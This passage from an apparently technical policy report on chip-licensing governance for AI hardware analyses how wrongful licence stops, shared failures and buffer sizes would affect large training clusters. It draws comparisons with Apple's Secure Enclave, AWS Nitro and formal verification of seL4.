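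Testing every pair of mechanisms would also miss some failures, such as the urgent-patch example, which needs firmware, attestation and licensing together. Seven mechanisms form 21 pairs, but 120 combinations of two or more. Nobody could test all 120 thoroughly in a complicated product, so reviewers have to start with mechanisms that share a key, a counter or a power supply, or that wait for one another.

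### Explicit interfaces and joint proofs

Supporters of layered controls can reply that engineers know how to contain these failures. Engineers can specify in each mechanism's interface what it needs from the others and what it provides, then prove that the combined design meets its goals. Lowe's correction did this on a small scale by adding one name to one message.

TLS is the best evidence that analyzing mechanisms together can catch composition failures early. Version 1.3, published in 2018, dropped the export options and made the server sign a record of the negotiation, including the chosen option. Researchers examined its drafts with automated proof tools, and in 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves late in a connection could fail when combined with a feature for resuming earlier connections. The designers corrected the draft before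 it became a standard, while the flaw was still easy to fix.

A governance stack could be simpler than TLS. With four layers and a few message types, its designers could check every pair of layers for conflicts. They could require that an unlicensed chip still be able to produce an attestation report, that a repair tool register the new measurements before changing the hardware, and that no firmware become mandatory until the issuer has approved its fingerprint. Each rule removes one of the conflicts described above.

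Intel (2026) describes a service, built with Nvidia, that checks the attestation reports of a central processor and its GPUs in one procedure. One organisation can then see both reports, which should make mismatched versions easier to diagnose. The service still has the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because someone with a stolen processor key could sign a report that the service would accept.

A proof that combined mechanisms are secure holds only if its assumptions are correct. O'Gara and colleagues attribute the Spectre and Meltdown attacks to leaks between layers of a system. The usual description of an instruction omits the traces left by work a processor does in advance, so a proof covering the layers together would have missed the leak if it relied on that description.

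Publishing the interface does not guarantee security either. Abelson and colleagues cite a Cisco design for wiretapping internet traffic, which was based on a European standard. The design had been public for several years before an IBM researcher pointed out in 2010 that it was insecure, and by then several carriers had installed insecure versions.

Secrecy makes joint proofs harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, found that the lack of published detail made it difficult to judge whether the system met its security requirements. A proof covering a whole server would need information from Nvidia, the maker of the central processor and the server manufacturer, and all three have commercial reasons to withhold it. A regulator could make disclosure to an independent laboratory a condition of approval. The proof would also need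 revising whenever one of the companies changed its part, because an upgrade could invalidate it, just as Ericsson's upgrade in Athens left a wiretap without an audit.

Finally, the designers would have to prove that every licensed chip will run, which is the property honest owners care about. A proof that no unlicensed chip can run does not show this. Whether a licensed chip keeps running depends partly on people outside the chip, so the guarantee can only be conditional. For example, the designers might prove that an approved owner's working chip never stops if the issuer answers every request within ten days and the owner always has more than ten days of licences in store. With Petrie's example licence and a chip running at 2 gigahertz, the owner would need at least two spare licences, plus one for each restart during the wait. Engineers could try to prove the guarantee for every legitimate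 sequence of patches, repairs and power cuts. Any sequence that broke it would be a composition failure found before any customer's chip had stopped.

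## What a wrongly stopped chip costs a training cluster

The loss from a wrongful stop depends on what the chip was doing. If it was one of thousands of chips answering users' questions, the owner loses that chip's share of the work. If it was part of a large training run, the whole run may stop. Training runs already stop often for ordinary reasons, so the loss from licensing depends on how many stops it would add.

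### Interruptions in existing clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval of 2.78 hours for the same run, which matches a count that includes Meta's 47 planned stops.

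One failed chip can halt the others in a cluster because they train synchronously. Each chip works on its own part of the data or the model, and all of them combine their results before starting the next step. If one chip's result is missing, the other chips wait. The operator then replaces the failed machine and restarts the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

When a chip stops, the cluster loses all work since the last checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints matters more as clusters grow. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about 47 times a day, or about every half hour. If it saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes and failures came at random, it would spend about 40% of its time repeating lost work. Wan and colleagues built a system that saves a checkpoint after every step, keeps tested spare machines ready, and slows training by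 less than 0.9%. A three-month job using the system on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

Other runs have had broadly similar failure rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give figures for two sizes of cluster at Meta, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller one with 17 failures in 55 days:

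| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day | Equivalent for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 0.47 | 47 a day |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 chips | 0.29, assuming eight chips per server | 29 a day |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 chips | 0.61 | 61 a day |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips | 0.80 | 80 a day |

The last row means a failure every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous job of that size took up to ten minutes, which left eight minutes of training between failures, or 44% of the time. Reconnecting the chips alone took about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000.

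Their solution divides the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand chips that each train a full copy of the model and regularly combine what they have learned. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts while the others keep training. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. They measured the delay on about 98,000 chips, but inferred from tests on 256 chips that the method does not harm the finished model.

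Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets groups of chips, called learners, train without waiting for one another. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, the system did useful work 40% of the time with all the chips in one group and 86% of the time with them split into 16 learners. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about six times the rate in Llama 3's training, so the test was demanding.

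Clusters of that size are no longer far off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. It would contain fewer than 1.4 million physical chips, because newer chips are faster than H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also notes that a site does not have to use all its chips for one training run.

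### Adding wrongful stops

If wrongful stops hit one chip at a time, their number is the rate per chip multiplied by the number of chips. A chip-day is one chip running for one day. For a cluster of 100,000 chips with Llama 3's failure rate, the effect would be:

| Wrongful stops | Extra interruptions | Increase | Time lost a year at 10 minutes each | Time lost a year at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
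| One per million chip-days | One every ten days | 0.2% | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| One per 100,000 chip-days | One a day | 2% | 61 hours | 18 hours |
| One per 10,000 chip-days | Ten a day | 21% | 25 days | 8 days |

An operator would hardly notice the first rate, but the last would be a serious expense. Petrie and Aarne ask only that false positives in flexHEG be infrequent. If "infrequent" means adding no more than 1% to the interruptions, a governance stack could wrongly stop each chip at most about once in 580 years. An enclosure that misfired once in fifty years would add about 12%.

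These estimates treat a wrongful stop like a hardware fault, which the operator fixes by switching to a spare. That works only if the spare already has a valid licence. The operator could check the licence when testing spares before they join a job.

Slowing a chip down can be worse for a training run than stopping it. If an unlicensed chip in a synchronous job of 100,000 dropped to 1% of its performance, as in RAND's version of licensing, all the others would have to wait for it at every step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that working but slow chips are hard to detect. When a failure produced an error message, Wan and colleagues usually detected it within about a minute and located it in 2 to 15 minutes, but diagnosing one hung job by hand took more than an hour and a half. A chip slowed by a licence check should therefore report the slowdown immediately, so that the operator can remove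 the chip from the job.

Wrong results take even longer to trace. In the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. A faulty security block in Petrie's embedded design could cause the same problem if it corrupted a calculation instead of halting it.

Operators can absorb many firmware faults if the faults affect one machine at a time. Some of the interruptions in that job came from a firmware bug that made solid-state drives stop accepting new data. Meta's automated tools found the affected servers and removed them, which they could not have done if every drive had failed in the same hour.

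### Failures that chips share

Engineers often describe reliability as availability, the proportion of time that something works. Suppose that each of the four layers of a governance stack is available 99.9% of the time, and that a chip needs all of them. If the layers fail independently, the chip's availability is the product of the four:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

The chip is then unavailable 0.4% of the time, or 35 hours a year. This total would be almost the same if no two layers ever failed at once, and would fall to about nine hours if all four always failed together. Whether layers fail independently therefore matters little to an honest owner compared with whether chips do.

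Suppose 100,000 chips each lost 35 hours a year at random times. About 400 would be down at any moment, and if each outage lasted an hour, another chip would stop every nine seconds on average. Salpekar and colleagues report that one training step takes about 20 seconds, so a synchronous job would rarely finish a step. If a shared licence service caused the same 35 hours of downtime, all the chips would stop together, and the job could run normally for the other 99.6% of the year. So an availability of 99.9% may be tolerable for a shared service, but it is far too low for a part inside each chip.

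Remedies for individual failures also do not work for shared ones. In Meta's replica system, a recovering group copies the latest state from chips that are still working. After a shared failure no chips are working, so the job has to return to a checkpoint in permanent storage. A company with several data centres cannot move the work to another one if they all depend on the same failed licence service.

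A single shared failure can also cause more downtime than many individual ones. At one wrongful stop per million chip-days and ten minutes per restart, the cluster would lose six hours a year to individual stops. If a firmware fault stopped every chip for a week, the cluster would lose as much time as it would to 28 years of individual stops.

Testing many chips reveals much less about shared failures than about individual ones. If 10,000 chips ran for 300 days without a wrongful stop, a manufacturer could be 95% confident that individual stops occur no more than once per million chip-days. But if all of them used one licence service, the trial would provide only 300 days of experience with that service, which is little evidence about an outage that happens once in ten years.

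An operator could limit the damage by updating one replica at a time and arranging for the replicas' licences to expire on different days. Chips within a replica have to work closely together, but separate replicas exchange only their training results, so they are more likely to tolerate different firmware versions. If a bad release stopped one of 16 equal replicas, the cluster would lose about 6% of its capacity. Staggering updates and expiry dates would not help if all the replicas contacted the same failed service, or if the regulator required everyone to update on the same day.

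### Separately written programs that fail together

A chip maker could also try to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same licence check. This approach, called N-version programming, relies on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

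Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile program, which had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

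The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Programmers of a licence check might likewise all overlook the same unusual case, such as a new licence arriving at the exact moment the old one expires.

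The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of misdescribing it.

A recent replication supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of the 48 failed on the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometry error, calculating the circle that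 passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also tested groups of three programs that decided by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting was therefore worthwhile, but far less effective than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Their figures imply that the average group would then have failed only about 0.3 times.

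Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, it may be infeasible to test whether programs fail independently. A chip maker that needs such a low rate therefore cannot assume that using two teams will achieve it.

Voting also helps an honest owner only if the majority can overrule a mistaken check. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. This is sensible for trains, because stopping is usually safe, but every mistake by either program causes a delay. Similarly, a chip that needs approval from every check stops if any one of them wrongly refuses.

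### Choosing the number of checks

If a chip needs approval from every check, as in Petrie's embedded design, an attacker has to beat all of them, but a single faulty check will stop the chip for an honest owner. Each check also adds code that an attacker might take over.

Three probabilities describe this trade-off. Let *b* be the chance that an attacker can bypass a given check, *f* the chance that the check wrongly stops an honest owner's chip during a year, and *t* the chance that an attacker can take over its code. For illustration, suppose that *b* is 10%, *f* is 0.1% and *t* is 1%, and that the checks are independent:

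| Outcome | Formula for *n* checks | One check | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker bypasses every check | *b*<sup>*n*</sup> | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| At least one check wrongly stops the chip | 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| The attacker takes over at least one check | 1 − (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup> | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3.9% |

Each added check makes bypassing all of them ten times less likely, while the other two probabilities rise slowly. On these numbers, a fourth check seems to add little risk for the protection it gives. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, four checks would cause about 400 wrongful stops a year, or roughly one a day.

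The result changes if the checks run as privileged code on the same processor, because an attacker who takes over one may be able to switch off the rest. The attacker can then escape the rules either this way or by bypassing every check. The combined chance of escape is 10.9% with one check, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with four, so the third check would make the chip slightly less secure as well as less reliable. The best number of checks depends on the values assumed, but once an attacker is very unlikely to bypass them all, another check mainly adds risk.

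Keeping the checks separate avoids much of this problem. Petrie's security blocks are small fixed circuits, so they contain little for an attacker to take over, and controlling one does not give control of the others. Petrie also aims to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use.

A chip could instead require approval from only three of its four checks. With the same invented values, the chance of a wrongful stop would drop from 0.4% to about 0.0006%, because two checks would have to fail together. The chance of a bypass would rise from 0.01% to 0.37%. A regulator might accept that trade-off, but the 0.0006% figure assumes that the checks fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the real improvement would be smaller.

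### How many licences to store

If a chip stores *B* days of licences and the issuer has an outage lasting *D* days, the chip loses no time when *D* is less than *B*. Otherwise it loses *D* − *B* days. With a seven-day buffer, a ten-day outage would cause three days of lost work.

In a synchronous job, the shortest remaining licence in the cluster matters more than the average. If most chips have two weeks left on their licences but a few hundred have only three days, the job will stop after three days unless the operator has enough licensed spares. Spreading expiry dates evenly across all chips, which protects customers who use chips separately, can therefore interrupt a training run repeatedly. A better schedule has all licences within a replica expire together and staggers expiry dates between replicas.

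A buffer also takes time to refill. After a five-day outage, a chip with a seven-day buffer has only two days left, and a second outage could stop it before the issuer has caught up.

The same buffer lets a chip diverted to a forbidden user run for up to *B* days after the issuer cuts it off. The 54 days of Llama 3 training used about 885,000 chip-days. If smugglers obtained 10,000 similar chips, a seven-day buffer would give them 8% of that computing, a 30-day buffer about a third, and a 90-day buffer slightly more than all of it.

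Smugglers can keep running diverted chips until the issuer discovers the diversion and the buffer runs out. If discovery takes 60 days, shortening the buffer from 14 days to seven reduces their total running time from 74 days to 67. Honest owners would lose half their protection to cut the smugglers' running time by less than a tenth. Faster detection would give the regulator more control without making legitimate data centres less reliable. The number and size of the licences also matter, because each licence uses up a fuse in Petrie's firmware design.

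### Keeping running work independent of the issuer

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies stored permission to AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent would periodically decide whether it may continue, and a signed licence would give it a fixed amount of computing until the next decision. The chip would enforce the limit locally. The paper requires that "nothing at inference time may depend on reaching the governance layer", where inference means running a finished model.

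The same rule would suit training, because large jobs already fail when they lose contact with supporting services. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had to restart a training run after a program that graded the model's answers became unreachable over the network. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a closer equivalent of a lapsed licence, in which a Reflection AI training job crashed when the credentials identifying it to other services expired partway through. Neither company was subject to chip licensing.

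Even with local enforcement, a chip's permission to run must be renewed. Petrie explains that a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location, so permission has to expire unless someone renews it. Chandra and colleagues propose a rule that protects running work from short outages, but their chips still halt when a licence expires.

The proposed timetable also leaves no margin for delay, because each licence ends when the next decision is due. An agent would stop if counting the votes or signing the new licence took even an hour. The issuer could prevent this by making the decision *B* days before the old licence ends. This would have the same effect as a buffer, so an agent that people had voted to stop would also keep running for another *B* days.

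Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt be a pause for review, with a fair procedure, instead of an instant shutdown. Even a short delay before the halt would help a training run. If the chips warned the job a few minutes before their licences expired, it could finish the current step and save a checkpoint to permanent storage. The owner would still lose the waiting time, but not the work already done.

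## Security hardware that has worked at scale

Billions of phones, laptops and servers already contain a separate security processor that can stop the machine, and mass failures among them are rare. This record is the best evidence that privileged controls can run reliably despite their complexity. CNAS argues that on-chip governance is feasible because similar mechanisms are already in use. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and many online games use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most PCs, to prevent cheating. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls Apple's Secure Enclave "highly reliable" but gives no failure rate. CNAS also accepts that commercial products would need hardening against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

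The TPM has also slowed honest users' machines. In 2022 AMD confirmed that the TPM built into its processors' firmware could make Windows computers freeze briefly while it used slow flash memory. AMD fixed the fault with new start-up firmware. A short freeze is an annoyance to someone playing a game, but in a synchronous training job a freeze on one chip would hold up all the others.

### Apple's Secure Enclave

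Apple introduced the Secure Enclave in the iPhone 5s in 2013. It is a small processor on the phone's main chip, with its own start-up code, protected memory and encryption engine. It checks passcodes, fingerprints and faces, and it holds the keys that unlock the phone's data. To test a passcode, it combines the guess with a secret that the factory built into that particular chip, so a thief cannot copy the data and try guesses on a faster computer. It also imposes increasingly long delays after repeated wrong guesses.

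Apple's *Hardware security overview* states the principle that security hardware should have a few separate, well-defined functions, because each extra function gives attackers another way in. According to Apple's *sepOS*, the firmware uses a customised version of the L4 microkernel, an operating-system core that does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. Apple does not publish the number of lines of code. Drivers and programs for tasks such as fingerprint matching run on top of the microkernel, so users have to trust more code than the microkernel alone.

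Updates work somewhat like Petrie's licence requests. The device sends Apple its chip's identity and a random number, and Apple returns a signature valid only for that chip and that installation. This stops an attacker from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. But the device needs Apple's approval only to install software, not to keep running it. If Apple's signing servers failed for a week, nobody could update or restore an iPhone, though working phones would carry on.

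Researchers have found serious flaws in Apple's chips. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the permanent start-up code of the main processor in iPhones from the 4S to the X. In 2020 the Chinese team Pangu presented a flaw in the Secure Enclave's permanent code on some older chips. Apple could not patch either flaw in devices it had already sold. Both attacks require physical access, so most phone owners could ignore them, but a regulator could not, just as it could not ignore the flaws in Intel's Management Engine.

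#### Phones that stopped after a repair

The best-known case of iPhones being wrongly disabled followed repairs to the fingerprint sensor. The Secure Enclave is paired with the sensor so that nobody can substitute one that steals or fakes fingerprints. In 2015 and early 2016, some iPhones with sensors replaced by independent shops worked until their next update. They then would not start, and the computer they were connected to showed "error 53".

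Apple at first defended the check as a security measure. In February 2016 it apologised, said the check was a factory test never meant to affect customers, and released software that got the phones working again but left the fingerprint sensor off. In 2018 an Australian court fined the company A$9 million for telling at least 275 customers that they had no right to a remedy.

The pairing that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for AI chips could cause the same trouble. Two features of Apple's remedy would be useful. The phones that had stopped working could still accept signed software, and the corrected version disabled only the part Apple could not trust. If the rules allowed it, a governed server with an unrecognised memory module could likewise keep computing and lose only its ability to attest.

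Apple's Activation Lock causes a different type of wrongful stop. It ties a device to its owner's account, so a thief cannot use the device after erasing it. Refurbishers have had to scrap working iPhones and MacBooks because the previous owners forgot to turn the lock off. AI chips are also resold, and a bankrupt data centre might have nobody left to unlock its chips for a buyer.

#### What the reputation implies

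Apple does not publish how often the Secure Enclave wrongly stops a device, but the number of devices gives a rough limit. The company has more than two billion in use, most of them with a Secure Enclave. The last column below shows what the same rate would do to a cluster of 100,000 AI chips with Llama 3's failure rate:

| Wrongful stops | Devices stopped a day, out of two billion | Share stopped in a year | Extra interruptions in the cluster |
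|---|---|---|---|
| One per million device-days | 2,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| One per 100,000 device-days | 20,000 | 0.4% | 2% |
| One per 10,000 device-days | 200,000 | 3.7% | 21% |

Apple could hardly hide a fault that disabled 73 million devices a year, so its record probably rules out the last row. The failures in the first row would be hard to notice among ordinary breakdowns, and even those in the second might be mistaken for poor manufacturing. Apple's example therefore suggests that a security processor can be reliable enough for a large training cluster, though a phone's security processor does a different job under much less heat and load.

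### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a closer comparison because its security hardware runs in data centres. AWS launched the Nitro System in 2017. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the foundation of all the company's modern rented servers. Some of those servers contain GPUs, so Nitro already controls access to AI chips.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three main parts. Nitro Cards are separate small computers that handle all the server's storage and network traffic. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and protects its firmware. The Nitro Hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines for different customers.

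One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, decides whether the server may start:

1. It checks its own start-up code, stage by stage.
2. It checks the firmware of the main board and the management controller.
3. It tells the Security Chip to release the main processors, which have been waiting in a halted state.

If the controller checks its own code and finds a change, it leaves the remaining start-up data encrypted, and the server goes out of service. This fails closed, like most of the proposed licence checks. After a false alarm, AWS loses the use of one server, but a customer can rent another from the same pool. Licensed spares could cover such failures in a governed cluster in the same way.

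The controller occupies much the same position as flexHEG's guarantee processor, so Nitro's record partly addresses Ansari's concerns about that design's reliability and speed. Nitro has run this way for years, and AWS reports that the cards encrypt network traffic without slowing it. But AI chips exchange more data than Nitro's cards have to inspect. An H100 can send neighbouring chips 450 gigabytes a second, nine times the capacity of the 400-gigabit-per-second network link that each H100 has in AWS's servers.

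AWS keeps the trusted code small by omitting networking software, a general file system and a command shell from the hypervisor, so an intruder would find few tools there. AWS can also replace the firmware on the cards, and the whole hypervisor, while customers' work continues, so it can patch flaws promptly without taking customers offline. In Petrie's firmware design, each restart uses up a licence and a fuse. Owners would avoid that loss if the chip maker could update the licence check without a restart.

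*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review of a related product by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that users must assume the hypervisor behaves correctly. In 2025 researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested that assumption by combining old processor flaws. They could read another customer's data on Google's cloud, but on AWS they could read only some of the hypervisor's own data, because Nitro hides customers' memory from the hypervisor.

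#### What an expired lease stops

AWS does not publish how often Nitro wrongly stops a server. It offers refunds if a single rented server is available for less than 99.5% of a month, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime. The 99.5% threshold is a commercial promise, not a measurement, and it covers every cause of failure.

An outage in October 2025 is better evidence because it involved something like licensing. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. On the night of 19 October, a database the software needed went down in the company's largest region, and leases began to expire. Servers that customers were already using kept running, since an expired lease only blocked changes such as starting a new virtual machine.

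When the database returned, the software had so many leases to renew at once that they timed out before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and restoring all the leases took about three hours.

AWS limited the harm by designing its leases so that expiry blocked new work but let existing work continue. A chip licence could treat jobs the same way. A dishonest owner would then start a very long job just before the licence expired, so the regulator would also need to set a final deadline for running jobs. The rule would still protect a training run from a short outage at the issuer.

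### Proving that the code is correct

Formal verification could make governance code more reliable than either company's ordinary testing does. Its best-known success in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel from the same L4 family as Apple's. In 2009, researchers completed the first proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. This matters because the compiler can introduce mistakes when it translates C into binary code.

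Other proofs cover security. According to seL4's 2026 conference abstracts, they guarantee that a program running on the kernel cannot, without permission, change data, learn information or interfere with another program's use of resources. The last guarantee is a form of availability. On a chip built this way, a crashed rule checker could not take memory or processing time from the code that accepts new licences.

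The proofs have limits. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, gives the original kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but left out 1,200 lines of start-up code and all the assembly, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2026 researchers were still working on a proof that programs cannot leak information through the timing of their actions.

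Proofs about how a chip enforces licences assume that the processor executes instructions correctly. A dishonest owner can make this assumption false by disturbing the chip's voltage until the processor skips an instruction. An honest owner has no reason to do this, so a proof that valid licences always work would hold for them unless the hardware fails by itself. Proofs may therefore do more to prevent wrongful stops than to prevent cheating.

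#### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has applied the same approach to a commercial product, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is the small hypervisor component that controls all access to customers' memory. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) names seL4 as one of the engine's inspirations and reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. In 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the total at about 330,000 lines, and the engine was by then in general use on AWS's newest servers.

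These proofs show that the verified code always finishes and never hits an error while running. This rules out panics, the deliberate halts that Rust programs make when something is wrong (AWS, 2026). A licence check with the same guarantee could not crash on a malformed file the way Falcon did in July 2024.

The proofs cover creating, running and closing virtual machines, but Chong and colleagues list the management of attached devices, which include GPUs, among the parts still to come. Saidi adds that the results depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware being correct.

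A proof also cannot correct a bad specification. Repaired iPhones stopped working because a check correctly detected an unfamiliar sensor, and a proof would have confirmed that the check worked as specified. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker at the 2026 seL4 conference, makes the wider point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

#### The cost of proof and the effect of AI

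Trustworthy Systems puts the total effort for seL4 at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and the invention of new tools. This comes to 300 verified lines per person-year, and the proof has about 27 lines for each line of C. The proof revealed 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that testing and early use had found.

At seL4's rate, proving a 3,000-line licence check correct would take ten person-years, which a large chip maker could easily fund. A 100,000-line flexHEG rule checker would take more than 300 person-years, and engineers would have to revise the proofs whenever the rules changed. Proof that takes this much work therefore suits a simple licence much better than a flexible set of rules.

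AI has made writing proofs much less work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. In *Formal Proof with LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) describes a project in which AI wrote about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics in two weeks. At that speed, a proof as long as seL4's, which is 200,000 lines, would take about three weeks. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report that AI agents produced thousands of lines of machine-checked code.

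These results are not yet enough to estimate what a verified kernel would now cost. In the seL4 benchmark, people had already written the code, the specification and the theorems. Kaliszyk's example followed a textbook, whereas the designers of a licence check would have to decide for themselves what should happen after a power cut or a failed repair. But if AI writes most of the proofs, engineers can spend their time on those decisions, and revising a proof after each update becomes practical. This weakens the argument that only very small mechanisms can be proved correct.

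### Where the comparison with governed chips fails

Apple and AWS built their hardware mainly for the machine's owner. The Secure Enclave protects a phone's owner from thieves, and Nitro protects AWS and its customers from one another and from AWS's own staff. If either stops a machine by mistake, the owner wants it working again, and the manufacturer has no reason to suspect a trick when the owner reports the fault. A licence issuer would have to treat the same report as a possible attempt to cheat.

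Apple's hardware sometimes blocks what its owner wants to do, by rejecting unapproved parts or locking out a second-hand buyer. The best-known cases of Apple devices being wrongly disabled were of this kind. This suggests that a governance stack would be less reliable than the Secure Enclave is in general, because the stack's main purpose would be to enforce rules against owners.

The possible rewards for attackers also differ. Apple offers up to $2 million, before bonuses, for the most serious attacks on its products, while Petrie's embedded design assumes an opponent with $1 billion to spend. Governments pay heavily to break into phones, so Apple also faces well-funded attackers, but it has never needed an enclosure that destroys the phone if it detects tampering. Payment-card terminals, which face more physical attacks, erase their keys when they detect tampering, and a hard knock or a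 flat backup battery can also trigger the erasure. The shop then needs a replacement terminal, which costs far less than an AI chip.

Apple and AWS also benefit from controlling their designs. Apple makes the phone's chip, firmware and operating system, and AWS designs Nitro and runs the servers that contain it. Engineers at one company can therefore test all the parts together and watch an update take effect. A governed server would involve a GPU maker, a processor maker, a server manufacturer, an operator and a licence issuer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that commercial security features are often so closely tied to one maker's other products that governments would struggle to make competitors copy them.

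AWS could avoid many of these problems on its own AI chips, because it already designs the chips, the Nitro Cards around them and the data centres. Licensing would probably work most reliably on those chips, but it would also achieve the least. A regulator can already inspect a large American cloud company, and smugglers obtain chips that leave the manufacturer's control, while AWS keeps its own.

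### Narrow mechanisms and the case for flexible ones

The successful examples have led several authors to favour mechanisms that do one limited job. Saidi argues that the Isolation Engine's small size makes it easier to audit and possible to prove correct. CNAS's 2024 working paper recommends starting with a simple check of which country a chip is in and doing more research on ambitious controls, because rushed designs may force a choice between security and usability.

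In 2024, RAND researchers proposed a narrow control called the "Fixed Set". As Ansari describes it, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, which would make it hard to assemble a large training cluster from smuggled hardware. If the chips stored the approved list permanently, they would not need a regular licence, so an outage at the issuer could not stop them. After a repair, a replacement chip would exchange data slowly with the others until someone added it to the group.

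The same RAND work found that the H100's security features do not protect its operation from physical attack. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering instead of absolute prevention, and divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely method | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding the rules | Altered firmware or disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
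| A well-funded group outside government | Electrical measurements and voltage glitches on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A government | Laboratory work on single chips, or sabotage in the factory | Leave traces that inspectors can find |

Ansari considers laboratory attacks on thousands of chips economically implausible even for a government. If that is right, preventing large-scale cheating does not require the self-destruct mechanisms that put honest owners' chips at risk. But evidence of tampering helps only if someone examines the chip. CNAS supports relying on such evidence only in places that allow occasional inspections, which excludes a hidden data centre full of smuggled chips.

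Narrow controls also go out of date. Ansari notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years, the largest training runs would grow 64-fold while a limit fixed in silicon stayed the same. The Fixed Set has a similar weakness, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

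Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEG so that its rules can change through updates. Governments could then respond to a new danger without replacing chips or negotiating a new treaty. They could also remove a rule that had become useless or was blocking legitimate work, which a fixed circuit would not allow. This flexibility requires more code and more frequent changes. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules are, and that keeping up with new AI methods could be slow and expensive.

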